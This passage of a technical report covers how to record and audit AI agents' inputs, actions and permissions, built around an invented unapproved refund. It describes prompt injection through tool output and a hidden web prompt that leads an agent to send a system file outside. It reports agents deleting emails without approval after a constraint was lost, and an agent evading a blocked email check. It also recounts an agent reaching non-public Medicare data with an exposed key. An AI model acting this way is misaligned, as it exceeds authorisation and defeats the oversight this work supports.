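4. the same for what came out, with pointers to the full text;
5. the checks that the harness ran, their results, and the constraints still in force;
6. for actions and rollbacks, identifiers for the state of the environment, transcript and memory, tied to the cache on the model's server.

One record's output is a later record's input, so a reviewer can follow the third and fourth groups back from the payment to the document that supplied the limit. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, covers part of this format for AI systems, including timestamps, component roles and tool-call identifiers. Shah and Kathrotia found that it lacks, among other things, trust labels and any record of which constraints a compaction dropped.

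The harness has to write these records itself, because a model may misreport what it read and a web page can contain a line falsely labelling it official company policy. In a replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line in a tool's output defeated a simple check of where information came from on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to link each result to the tool call that requested it and ignore any claim about origin in the result's text.

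The record of context assembly should also show whether the harness enforces each rule in the instructions. Yan studied instruction files for a coding agent and found that 84 to 96 percent of the security rules in them had no matching control in the harness. If the retailer's instructions said "refunds above $50 need approval" and no code checked this, the record should note that the rule depended entirely on the model following it.

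Agents can break a rule even when it stays in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026), a study of compaction and safety constraints, cites work by Gamage in which agents broke prohibitions more often as a conversation got longer. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text, while *Governance Decay* attributes the violations it studied to compaction deleting the rule. The violation looks the same from outside in both cases, but a reviewer with the saved context can check whether the rule was still there. This matters for the repair because better summaries would help only if the rule had been deleted.

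### What compaction loses

According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction has become a routine part of long runs. Many systems trigger it before the context is full because models become less accurate as their context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes the process as a rule for updating the context. Let *z*ₜ be the context at step *t*, *a*ₜ the agent's action and *o*ₜ the resulting observation. Adding the new material gives

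*z̄*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

where ⊕ joins pieces of text. With a length budget *B* and a compactor *C*, the next context is

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *z̄*ₜ₊₁ if its length is at most *B*, and *C*(*z̄*ₜ₊₁; *B*) otherwise.

The second compaction therefore works on the output of the first. A dropped constraint is gone for the rest of the run unless something outside this loop restores it. If a compactor kept a constraint nine times out of ten, and the losses were independent, the constraint would survive five compactions about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

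Real compactors often do much worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

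The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the message to continue could have prompted some deletions by itself. The summaries give better evidence. The instruction survived in the summaries of 25 of the 100 sessions, and only two of those sessions (8 percent) had unapproved deletions. Of the other 75 sessions, 28 (37 percent) had them. When the experimenters repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction seems to have caused many of these deletions, but the 13 sessions that had them just after a reminder suggest that it was not the only cause.

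They then built a larger test, ConPACT, which inserts constraints such as this one into long histories and checks whether they survive compaction. It covers ordinary chat, tool use and long research tasks. On average, the compactors kept 17 percent of the constraints. One commercial model kept 98 percent in its best setting and 6.7 percent in its worst. Two methods that do not use a language model to write a summary kept none. One of these kept only the last five turns, so it would almost certainly have lost a constraint from the first turn.

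The 17 percent figure may make compaction look worse than it usually is. To fill 100,000 tokens, the chat test joined about 128 separate conversations on average, and a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first as no longer relevant. But no compactor kept more than 28.6 percent of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, where the material had not been artificially joined. Retention was much higher for short histories, at around 90 percent in the tool-use test when the history was only 10,000 tokens long.

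ConPACT tests instructions from users, whereas the retailer's limit was in a policy passage that the agent had looked up, and a summariser may treat the two differently. Still, both are conditions on how to do the task, and summaries tend to concentrate on the task itself. A summary that omits the amount above which someone must approve a refund is still likely to include "Resolve the customer's refund request".

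The simplest record of a compaction is the text before and the text after. Keeping the earlier text is especially important when the replacement is unreadable, as with the encrypted item in Codex. Shah and Kathrotia also propose that the harness list the identifiers and constraints that each pass kept or dropped. Ordinary code can check for an order number by searching the summary for the same string. A constraint is harder to check because the summary may paraphrase it. That check takes another model call, and the record should include the call's prompt and answer.

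Such a list can also prevent the loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues extracted the constraints separately and attached them to the compacted context, which kept more than 90 percent of them in all three settings. Asking the compactor to take special care of constraints worked less well, and it still kept less than 40 percent of them in the chat test. Another option is to replace old tool results with placeholders and keep the rest of the text unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which this solved as many software problems as summarising did, at lower cost. The record then has to show that the model received a placeholder, or a reviewer may assume that it received the original result.

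### How a claim gains authority in memory

Persistent memory can bring information from a conversation weeks earlier into a run. A memory system typically picks out facts and preferences from a transcript, rewrites them as short entries and merges them with older ones. In the process, it can keep a claim but drop the reason to doubt it.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. In their example, a user's own statement and an unconfirmed third-party report are both stored in memory as "The user lives in Seattle", although only the user's statement should permit an agent to change the user's profile. To measure how often this happens, they wrote 350 pairs of histories containing the same claim, which came from the user in one history and from a source with no authority for the later action in the other. They used the pairs to test seven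 methods of writing memories, most adapted from widely used systems, with seven language models.

Of the 49 combinations, 48 failed at least once in 350 cases by giving a claim more authority than its source allowed. But the average failure rate was 17.8 percent of cases, ranging from 5.2 percent for one model to 30.4 percent for another. The one combination with no failures had stored none of the unauthorised claims, so it could not have misrepresented one.

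However, the 17.8 percent is a share of all the unauthorised claims, including the many that the systems forgot. They kept only 26 percent of these claims, and more than two thirds of those they kept (17.8 out of 26.0) came out with too much authority. This proportion is more relevant for a retailer deciding whether to trust an entry that is already in memory. Telling the memory writer to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement cut the failures from 55.8 to 9.9 percent of cases in a version of the test that forced the systems to keep the claim.

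Zhan and colleagues also tested whether agents acted on the claims. When given a memory with its source removed, agents took the unauthorised action in 50.3 percent of cases. In a full pipeline, where the system wrote and retrieved its own memories, the rate was 16.9 percent. Attaching an authority label to each entry reduced that rate to zero and left success on legitimate tasks almost unchanged, at about 40 percent.

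Naming the source in a memory's text may not be enough. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) studied how memory systems turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident statement, which an agent then relies on to grant access. Agents hardly ever granted access when the entry read "recorded but never verified". They granted it about equally often for a bare assertion, an assertion with a named source, and one with a forged authoritative source. Agents therefore responded to the entry's tone but not to the named source, which is a good argument for keeping the source label outside the text, where the harness can check it. *Manufactured Confidence* also notes that preserving doubt in the memory store does not stop an attacker who writes confidently from the start, and recommends that no important action depend on a single memory.

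The retailer would also have to decide what its labels mean. In Zhan and colleagues' test, a direct statement from the user counts as authorisation. The refund agent's user is a customer, who can authorise a change to their own address but cannot establish that a manager approved a payment. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat labels as set by each organisation's policy and do not propose a fixed ranking of sources.

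Memories also go out of date. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which, once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memory only added entries did worse than agents with no memory. Revoking the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. A consolidation record should therefore list the entries that each new entry replaces, so a reviewer can tell whether "the refund limit is $100" was still in force on the day of the refund.

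### When a rollback leaves something behind

After a rollback, even an exact copy of the text sent to the model can be a misleading record of its input. As a model processes text, its server computes intermediate values for each token and can store them in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid processing the same text again. Suppose the agent tries one approach, and the harness rejects it and deletes that part of the transcript, but the server continues from the old cache. The next request no longer contains the deleted text, but the model still uses values computed from it.

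In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether this changes what an agent does. They set up nine cases for each of seven openly available models, 63 in all, in which an agent had to make a protected decision, such as who should receive a sensitive document. In every case they fed the model the same tokens at the decision step and varied only the cache. The discarded material changed the decision in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with a cache rebuilt from the remaining transcript. The old cache had the same effect as leaving the discarded text in the request.

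The 25 cases are not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because Zhang and Yang wrote the material to influence the decision and the models differed sharply. Two models failed in all nine cases, and three failed in none. The problem also occurs only if the server keeps a session's cache after the harness has abandoned part of the session. Many servers are unaffected because they reuse cached work only where the new request contains exactly the same text. Zhang and Yang list commercial services that hide their caches as unknown.

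If the refund agent had this fault, a reviewer would find no trace of the discarded text in the saved context and rule it out as the cause. Rerunning the model from the saved text would mislead the reviewer further, because the new run would start with a clean cache and probably ask for approval. The reviewer might then attribute the refund to chance in sampling. To prevent this, the rollback record has to identify the cache used with the restored transcript, or include a note that the provider does not disclose it.

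When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent has its own context, so it needs its own input record, linked to the first agent's. Without that link, a reviewer could find the $50 rule in the first agent's context and never learn that the second agent, which made the payment, had not received the rule.

### Data access as a separate event

A trace normally includes the tool call that looked up an order or searched the help pages. This doesn't fully describe the data access. A tool may turn one short request into several database queries, and the harness may cut a long result before the model receives it. A data-access event should cover:

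- who asked, meaning the agent, its session and the software account it used;
- on whose behalf, and which person or organisation is responsible;
- what permission applied at that moment;
- the purpose of the request;
- the exact query, including filters and limits;
- what came back, with document or record versions;
- what the harness put into the context.

The last two differ often enough to justify separate fields. For any data source, let *A* be the data that the agent's account could read, *R* what a query retrieved, *S* what the harness showed to the model and *U* what affected the output. Normally

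*U* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *A*

so each set lies inside the next. The refund agent's account might be able to read two million customer records. One query retrieves 40 of them, the harness shows the model three, and the decision depends on one.

People investigating an incident may need different sets. A security team assessing how much damage a stolen password could do needs *A*. A privacy officer needs *R*, because the 37 records that never reached the model still left the database. The finance reviewer mostly needs *S*. Logs can record these three sets directly, but not *U*, because a document can be in the context without affecting the decision.

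Many systems obscure the first three fields on the list by connecting every agent to a database through one service account. This lets the retailer manage only one password and set of permissions. But the account needs every permission that any of its users might need, so the database will return another customer's order to an agent that should be handling only one customer. The database's log also shows the same account name for every request. If the harness doesn't pass along the session and the customer, the retailer can add them later only by matching timestamps, which can fail when two sessions make similar requests at the same time.

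Narrower permissions help only if something checks them against the details of each request. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks that all controlled which tools an agent could use but did not, by default, check the values in each call. An agent with permission to use "look up order" could therefore look up any order, unless the tool itself refused. The access event needs to record the permission for the specific order and customer, because permission to use the tool does not show that the agent was allowed to access that order.

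### Labels and lineage

Once data enters the context, it loses its original permissions unless the harness attaches them. Shah and Kathrotia give each piece of text an integrity label, which shows how far to trust its source, and a confidentiality label, which shows how sensitive it is. For example, the current refund policy would be trusted and not very sensitive, while a customer's message would be untrusted and private.

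When the harness combines several pieces, the cautious rule is to give the result the lowest trust and the highest sensitivity of anything that went into it:

*I*(output) = min *I*(inputs), *C*(output) = max *C*(inputs)

where *I* is integrity and *C* is confidentiality. The rule is safe but blunt. If a summary covers the refund policy and the customer's message, all of it becomes untrusted and private, including the $50 limit. A check that accepts limits only from trusted text would then reject the correct one. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the origin of each claim.

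That second suggestion calls for lineage, the recorded path of a piece of information through every copy, summary and use. With lineage, a reviewer can trace the payment back to the outdated page. If the retailer discovers the outdated page first, it can trace it forwards to every summary, memory entry and refund that the page may have affected. Tracing forwards is arguably more valuable, because deleting the page doesn't remove "the refund limit is $100" from the memory of an agent that has already saved it.

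A language model's output does not show which parts of the input went into each sentence. A harness can list the entire context as the source of every output, which is accurate, but soon the record shows everything as derived from everything else. Alternatively, it can have a model pick the most likely source, as Zhan and colleagues did when they assigned their authority labels, and accept some mistakes. Partial lineage also has limited value. In a shared memory system that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the harness had to record 75 to 90 percent of the lineage before it could block the leaks the researchers had measured.

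### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how far access records can establish what an agent read. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the incident in a later review of billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and had documented it internally by August 12. It did not notify the agency that runs the portal until September 10.

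The government's own systems had not raised the alarm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. At least in this case, the agent's operator had the useful record.

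OpenAI's account of what the agent had accessed changed during September. The September 10 email described program files, settings, a list of files and a small test file, and said the review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Later that month, a spokesperson told Information Age that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). On September 28, the company published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its list of what was accessed, as reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), includes credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. According to all these accounts, the review found no access to individual patients' records.

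The agent had stopped acting long before the first of these statements, so the change came from the investigation. A raw trace may contain a credential in the middle of a long file, with no field marking it as a credential. If the harness had labeled each result by sensitivity as it came back, the reviewers could have searched for the labels. By then, OpenAI was using AI models to go through about 50 petabytes of data, more than people could read.

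The same review shows why a record needs a separate field for permission. At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI could describe the data they retrieved, but wrote that it was unclear how much of it should have been accessible, because that depended on the owning agency's policies. The agents' assigned task, researching public spending, was legitimate, but it did not entitle them to bypass an access control.

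### The refund agent's record

With these records in place, the finance reviewer who opens the file on the $80 refund would find much more than an amount, a time and an account name. Here is an invented input record for the model call that requested the payment:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact model and harness versions, temperature 1, seed saved |
| System instructions | Version 12, "follow the refund policy", with no amount |
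| Tool definitions | Order lookup, help search, refund payment with an optional approval field |
| Compacted history | Summary written five calls earlier; "$50" appears in the text it replaced but not in the summary |
| Customer's messages | Four messages and a photo, none mentioning approval |
| Retrieved passages | Outdated refund page with the $100 limit; a page about return shipping |
| Memory entries | One, stating that the customer prefers email |
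| Server state | No rollback during the session |

The record of the help search adds the following:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Asked by | Refund agent, with session number, through the shared support account |
| On behalf of | The customer who placed the order; the support department is responsible |
| Permission | Help pages and this customer's orders |
| Purpose | Decide a refund request |
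| Query | "refund approval limit", five results, no filter for current pages |
| Returned | Five passages, with the outdated page first and the current $50 policy fifth |
| Entered the context | The first two passages |

The search found the correct policy, but the harness discarded that passage before calling the model. A reviewer with only the search engine's log would see the $50 rule among the results and might conclude that the model had ignored it.

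The reviewer can now go back to the four explanations:

| Explanation | What it requires | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky sample despite the correct rule | The $50 rule in the context | No $50 rule anywhere in the context | Eliminated |
| Outdated help page | The $100 page in the context | The page, in first place | Still possible |
| Compaction dropped the limit | The rule before compaction and not after | Exactly that | Still possible |
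| Hidden instruction | An instruction in the customer's message | None in the text or the photo | Eliminated |

Unlike the one-line log, this record would be impossible under the first and fourth explanations, so their probability falls to zero if the record is accurate and complete. Records can be incomplete. In February 2026, OpenAI learned from a customer that a faulty setting had been silently dropping some customers' audit-log events. Chance is also still part of the explanation, though a smaller part, because the model might have asked for approval on some runs even with only the outdated page to go by.

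The two remaining explanations are compatible, because compaction removed the $50 limit and the search then supplied the $100 one. The retailer can already set the search to skip outdated pages and the harness to keep limits through compaction. But it cannot tell from the record whether the agent paid because it read the $100 limit or because it no longer had the $50 one. If an agent with no limit in its context would also have paid, removing the outdated page will not prevent the next unapproved refund.

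## Recording actions and following them across systems

The input record ends with the model's request to refund $80. Several programs must then act before the customer gets the money. The harness turns the request into a message for the payment system, a permission check may allow or stop it, the payment system replies, and the retailer's ledger changes. The retailer's one-line log records these steps as a single event. This matters little when every step goes as intended, but when a refund is wrong, a reviewer can't tell from the log where the error occurred.

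### The five parts of an action

A full action record keeps five parts separate. The middle column continues the invented refund case:

| Part | The $80 refund | Fields to save |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The model requests a refund of $80 and leaves the approval field empty | Tool name, full arguments, tool-call identifier, the model call that produced it |
| Permission decision | No check ran | Rule and its version, facts checked, outcome (allowed, blocked, pending or approved), approver, exact content approved, time |
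| Call sent | The harness sends 8,000 cents through the shared support account | Final arguments, destination, account, attempt number, time |
| Reply | First attempt timed out; second accepted | Full returned data, status or error, time |
| Lasting effect | One ledger entry for $80 | Entry identifier, amount, state before and after, any later reversal |

The amount can change between the model's request and the harness's call. Here the payment system counts in cents, so the harness multiplies the requested amount by 100. If a bug made it multiply twice, the customer would receive $8,000 instead of $80, and a reviewer who saw only the call the harness sent might blame the model for the harness's error.

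When the payment system takes too long to answer, the harness records a timeout, but the payment may still have gone through. To retry safely, the harness can attach an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across attempts so that the payment system recognises repeats and pays only once. The harness needs to record each attempt separately with that key, but only the ledger shows whether the customer was paid once ($80) or twice ($160).

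The permission field needs an explicit value for "no check ran". If the field is empty, a reviewer can't tell whether the harness skipped the check or ran it and failed to save the result.

### An email blocked, altered and approved

Saving only the action that finally succeeded can mislead even when the entry is accurate. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. An auditor can find both actions in the log. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked, and that a person approved the altered version:

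| Attempt | Proposed | Permission | Sent | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original email | Blocked by a policy check | Nothing | None |
| Second | Altered email | Approved by a person | Altered email | Recipient has the email |

The auditor needs the first row to tell whether this was a clean run or a retry that got around the policy, and can use it to compare the two drafts. Suppose the check blocked the original because it contained a customer's account number. If the agent then removed the number, the check worked as intended. If the agent instead spelled the number out in words, the new draft got past the check with the number still in it, and the approver may not have noticed. The mail server's logs can't replace the first row because the blocked email never reached the server.

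The approval record should include the person's name, the time, and a copy or hash of the text they approved, because the agent might send a different draft. It should also show whether the person knew about the earlier block.

Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a tool some of them built, as evidence that software can record all this. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs and saves the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It records allowed, blocked, pending and approved as separate states.

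They also propose two measures of how well a log records actions. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Record fidelity is the average share of the needed fields that the log keeps for those actions:

fidelity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*F*ᵢ ∩ *K*ᵢ| / |*F*ᵢ|

where *n* is the number of recorded actions, *F*ᵢ the fields needed to reconstruct action *i*, and *K*ᵢ the fields the log kept. If the retailer's log lists every refund, its coverage is 100 percent. If reconstructing a refund takes 12 fields and the log keeps the amount, time and account, its fidelity is only 25 percent.

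The fidelity score weights all fields equally, so a log that lacks a crucial field can still score high. A log missing only the approval, for example, would score 11 out of 12, or 92 percent.

### Recording inside the agent framework

Engineers can collect these fields in the agent's own software, at a gateway that its calls pass through, or in the operating system. Recording in the agent's software is the most common. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that replaces each public method of an agent with a wrapper. The wrapper writes a start event, runs the original method, and writes a completion or error event with the duration. The package also records exchanges with the model, including any reasoning the model writes out. To record contact with outside systems, it patches common Python libraries for web requests and databases, so developers don't have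 to log each query by hand.

A recorder inside the agent can capture context that an outside recorder lacks, such as which step of a plan led to a call. But AgentTrace's wrapper saves only summaries of arguments and results, so the log might show that the refund method received three arguments without showing that one was 80. The wrapper also covers only public methods by default. If a developer moved the payment into a private method while tidying the code, it could disappear from the wrapper's part of the log without the developer noticing.

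If logging fails, AgentTrace lets the agent continue. That is reasonable for an agent that drafts text, but a retailer might prefer to stop a payment it can't record. The paper describes the design as low-overhead but includes no measurements of overhead or of how many actions AgentTrace captures.

Recording code of this kind must also match the framework it records. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that engineers must find suitable places in each framework to attach the code, test its output, and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the resulting code.

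The largest gap appears when an agent starts another program. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command can bypass a framework's logging. The framework records that the agent ran a script and that the script succeeded, but not which files the script opened or which servers it contacted.

### Recording at a gateway

A gateway is a server that relays calls to models or tools. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a commercial gateway, in public preview, that logs every model call passing through it. It also logs calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. For each tool call, it records the identity behind the call and whether the call completed, failed or was denied by policy. Developers only have to direct their software to the gateway's address, so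 the gateway can log calls even from a short script with no logging code.

The gateway misses anything that takes another route. A tool that runs inside the agent's own process makes no network call for the gateway to log, and a payment tool may contact the payment service directly. An engineer can also easily bypass the gateway by accident, for example by entering the model provider's own address during a test and leaving it in the settings. The agent then works normally, but the gateway records nothing. Snowflake's gateway can combine its log with traces from the agent's side, which would help fill some of these gaps.

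### Recording in the operating system

Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight records an agent's activity from the operating system's kernel, using eBPF, which lets small, safety-checked programs run there. One set of probes attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's exchanges with the model in readable form. Another follows kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server.

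AgentSight then has to work out which model response led to which event. It uses three clues:

- The event came from the agent's process or from a process that it started, directly or through others.
- The event happened soon after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- The event involved a filename, web address or command that also appeared in the response.

In one test, an agent was asked to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt got it to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from fetching the page to sending the file, and merged them into 37. A second language model then read the merged trace and identified a likely attack. A framework's log might have contained only a successful build command.

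Recording with AgentSight added an average of 2.9 percent to the running time across three coding tasks, each run three times with it and three times without. The evidence on detection is much more limited, because it consists of individual case studies that don't report a false alarm rate.

The three clues don't always establish causal relationships, although Zheng and colleagues write that they do so definitively. If a script waits a minute before sending a file, the process tree still connects the transfer to the agent, but the time window no longer connects it to a particular response. An agent can also hand work to a program that was already running, such as a scheduler, which isn't a descendant of the agent's process. Someone can bypass the recording by accident, by moving the agent to a machine without the probes or using an encryption library that the probes don't cover.

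For the refund, the recording positions would capture different parts of the action:

| Part | Agent framework | Gateway | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Yes | If model calls pass through it | From the readable model traffic |
| Permission decision | Checks made in the framework | Its own decisions | Rarely |
| Call sent | For wrapped tools, perhaps only a summary | If the call passes through it | The connection or command |
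| Reply | For wrapped tools, perhaps only a summary | If the call passes through it | Sometimes |
| Lasting effect | No | No | Only on the same machine, such as a changed file |

None of them captures the ledger entry, so the payment system has to supply it, along with an identifier that links it to the agent's call.

### What existing methods leave out

The log-analysis survey by Wang and colleagues, published in November 2026, compares logging methods by where, what and how they record. A method may record at the level of whole runs, single calls to models or tools, or communication between agents or other components. It may record any of the five kinds of content described earlier, from the agent's state to its permissions. It may be built into the agent's software, as in AgentTrace, or work by interception at a boundary, as in AgentSight or a gateway.

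Existing methods usually record inputs, outputs, timing and state, but are least consistent in recording permissions and the agent's stated reasoning. The survey attributes this to how easily software can observe each kind of information. A tool call passes through code that can copy it, whereas the permission behind it may be stored in another system, and someone has to deliberately attach it to the action. Recording the agent's identity doesn't count as recording its permissions, so a log that names the refund agent but not its authority to pay $80 lacks the information the finance reviewer most needs.

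The survey similarly finds that many methods record what happened on each side of an exchange between agents but lose the relationship between the two. Most methods also build recording into the agent's software, and only a few combine this with interception from outside. Using both would help because each can fill gaps in the other. A shell command missing from the framework's log still produces kernel events, and the framework can supply the purpose that kernel events lack.

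### How distributed tracing works

To combine records from several systems, software needs a way to recognise which entries belong to the same run. Distributed tracing does this with identifiers that travel with each request. For the refund, it would work like this:

1. The customer's message arrives, and the first service creates a trace identifier, a long random number for everything that follows.
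2. The service opens a span, which is a timed record of one operation. The span has its own identifier and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it.
3. When one service calls another, it includes the trace identifier and its current span identifier in the request, usually in a standard header.
4. The receiving service reads the header and opens a child span with the same trace identifier and the caller's span as its parent.
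5. Each service sends its spans to a shared store, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent links to rebuild the tree.

Because the links are explicit, the tree doesn't depend on different machines having synchronised clocks. Here is a shortened tree for the refund:

```
Customer message received
└─ Refund agent run
   ├─ Model call: requests order lookup
   ├─ Tool: order lookup
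   │  └─ Order database query
   ├─ Model call: requests help search
   ├─ Tool: help search
   ├─ Model call: requests $80 refund
   └─ Tool: refund payment
      ├─ Permission decision: no check ran
      ├─ Payment request, attempt 1: timed out
      └─ Payment request, attempt 2: accepted
         └─ Payment service
            └─ Ledger entry: $80
```

A reviewer can start at the ledger entry and follow the parent links up to the customer's message. The model's request for $80 and the payment tool that carried it out are siblings in the tree, so the tool-call identifier connects them.

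Parent links do not show what a step relied on. The help search and the refund payment are both children of the agent run, and nothing in the tree connects the $100 limit on the outdated page to the payment. Nian and colleagues point out that the dependencies between steps in traces generally have to be inferred. The input record narrows the possibilities by showing which search results were in the context when the model requested the refund.

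### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record by default

Spans from different companies' software are much easier to combine if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* supply such names for model calls, tool calls and agents. Support is spreading. According to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026), Anthropic launched a public beta in October 2026 that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its Claude platform to developers' existing monitoring tools.

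The conventions are not yet a finished standard. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, which TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, describes as still in "Development" and evolving independently. A retailer that adopts them should save the version of the conventions with each trace, because a field that is later renamed could otherwise appear to be missing.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the text published before the move, tells developers of recording software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. Its reasons are size, sensitivity, storage cost and regulation. Tool arguments, tool results, search queries and retrieved documents are also opt-in.

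With default settings, the span for the refund's payment tool call would contain the tool's name and type, the call's identifier and times, and an error code if the call failed. Because the refund amount is an argument, the span would omit it, although the retailer's one-line log includes it.

Users who want the content can put it in the spans, or store it separately and put a reference in the span. The conventions describe the first option as best suited to settings such as testing, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow it, and recommend the second for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Separate storage lets an engineer see timings without having access to customers' messages. It also helps with sampling, in which a tracing system keeps only some of its traces to save money, because under the conventions, software that offers a hook for separate storage should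 call it whether or not the tracing system keeps the span.

Even with every option turned on, the trace doesn't record the permission decision. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives completing a financial transaction as an example of what an agent might do, but the published tool span has no field for who allowed it. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* attributes this gap to the conventions' intended audience. A developer debugging a failure needs the agent's name and version, which the conventions include. An auditor also needs to know who authorised the agent and under what constraints. OpenTelemetry lets users define their own fields, so the retailer could record this information, but another company's software might not be able to interpret it.

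### Where the chain breaks

A trace can split in two without producing an error. For example, the retailer's payment requests might pass through an old message queue that copies the amount and account but discards the header. The payment service would then receive a request with no trace identifier and, as tracing software normally does, start a new trace. Everything below the second payment attempt would disappear from the tree above and appear in a separate trace as a payment with no apparent origin. If both sides saved the idempotency key, a reviewer can still use it to join the two traces. Otherwise the reviewer has to match amounts and times, which is unreliable when several customers receive $80 in the same minute.

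Shell commands cause a similar break because a program doesn't send a web header when it starts another program on the same machine. It can instead pass the identifiers in environment variables, which are settings that the new program inherits. In 2026 OpenTelemetry was still asking developers to help stabilise its method for doing this.

When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, each may keep a good record of its own work with no link between the two records. In another example from Nian and colleagues, one agent gives a task to a second, which uses a third-party skill (an add-on with instructions or code) to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's call but doesn't show the first agent's role or that the system chose the skill during the run. An auditor would see which agent made the call and could easily hold the wrong component responsible.

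They measure this by following the chain of responsibility from whatever carried out the action back to whoever requested it. Suppose the support agent had passed the refund to a separate payment agent. The full chain would be

payment service ← refund tool ← payment agent ← support agent ← customer

If the log identifies only the first three, the recovered depth is 3 out of 5. A second measure is the share of actions with a complete chain, and this refund would not count as complete. Aegis has the same weakness because it records the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation behind them.

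Passing the trace identifier to the payment agent would restore the link, but it wouldn't show what authority the agent had. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that build sub-agents during a run from whatever skills and tools are available, and warns that permissions can pass between agents improperly. The delegation entry needs to record the new agent's configuration as well as its task and permissions, because the agent may no longer exist when someone investigates. In a promising design by Mishra and colleagues, described in the log-analysis survey, agents reach outside tools through a shared gateway that attaches the delegation and authorisation to each action.

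Breaks in a trace are hardest to repair when someone copies an agent's output into an email, report or support ticket. The copied text lacks its trace identifier, which Nian and colleagues regard as normal in real deployments. Suppose the refund agent writes "refund approved" in a ticket, meaning only that the payment system accepted the request. The next day another agent reads the ticket, takes it to mean that a manager approved the payment, and refunds the delivery charge as well. The second refund has a complete trace, but it starts at the ticket and has no link to the first refund.

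The retailer could have its software add the trace identifier to every ticket that an agent writes. That works until someone copies the sentence without the identifier. The retailer could also save hashes of everything its agents write and compare later text against them, but changing one word breaks the match.

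## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

The finance reviewer's conclusions about the $80 refund could be wrong if someone later changed or deleted an entry in the record, for instance by replacing "no check ran" with "approved by a manager", or if the software never recorded an event. Cryptography is good at exposing later changes, but finding an unrecorded event requires a separate source of evidence.

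### Detecting later changes

The simplest protection is an append-only log, in which the storage system accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions. This protection depends on the trustworthiness of the people who control the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the organisation running the agent also runs the log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

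A hash chain makes an edit detectable even if the storage allows it. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. In the version described by *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, the hash of entry *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

where *H* is a standard hash function and *e*ᵢ the entry's contents. Here is a chain for the refund, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
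|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model requests an $80 refund | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | No permission check ran | 7c1e | b408 |
| 3 | Payment system pays $80 | b408 | 29fd |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Approved by a manager". An auditor who recomputes its hash gets d93a, which doesn't match the stored b408. If the editor also replaces the stored hash with d93a, entry 3 still gives b408 as the previous hash, so the check fails there.

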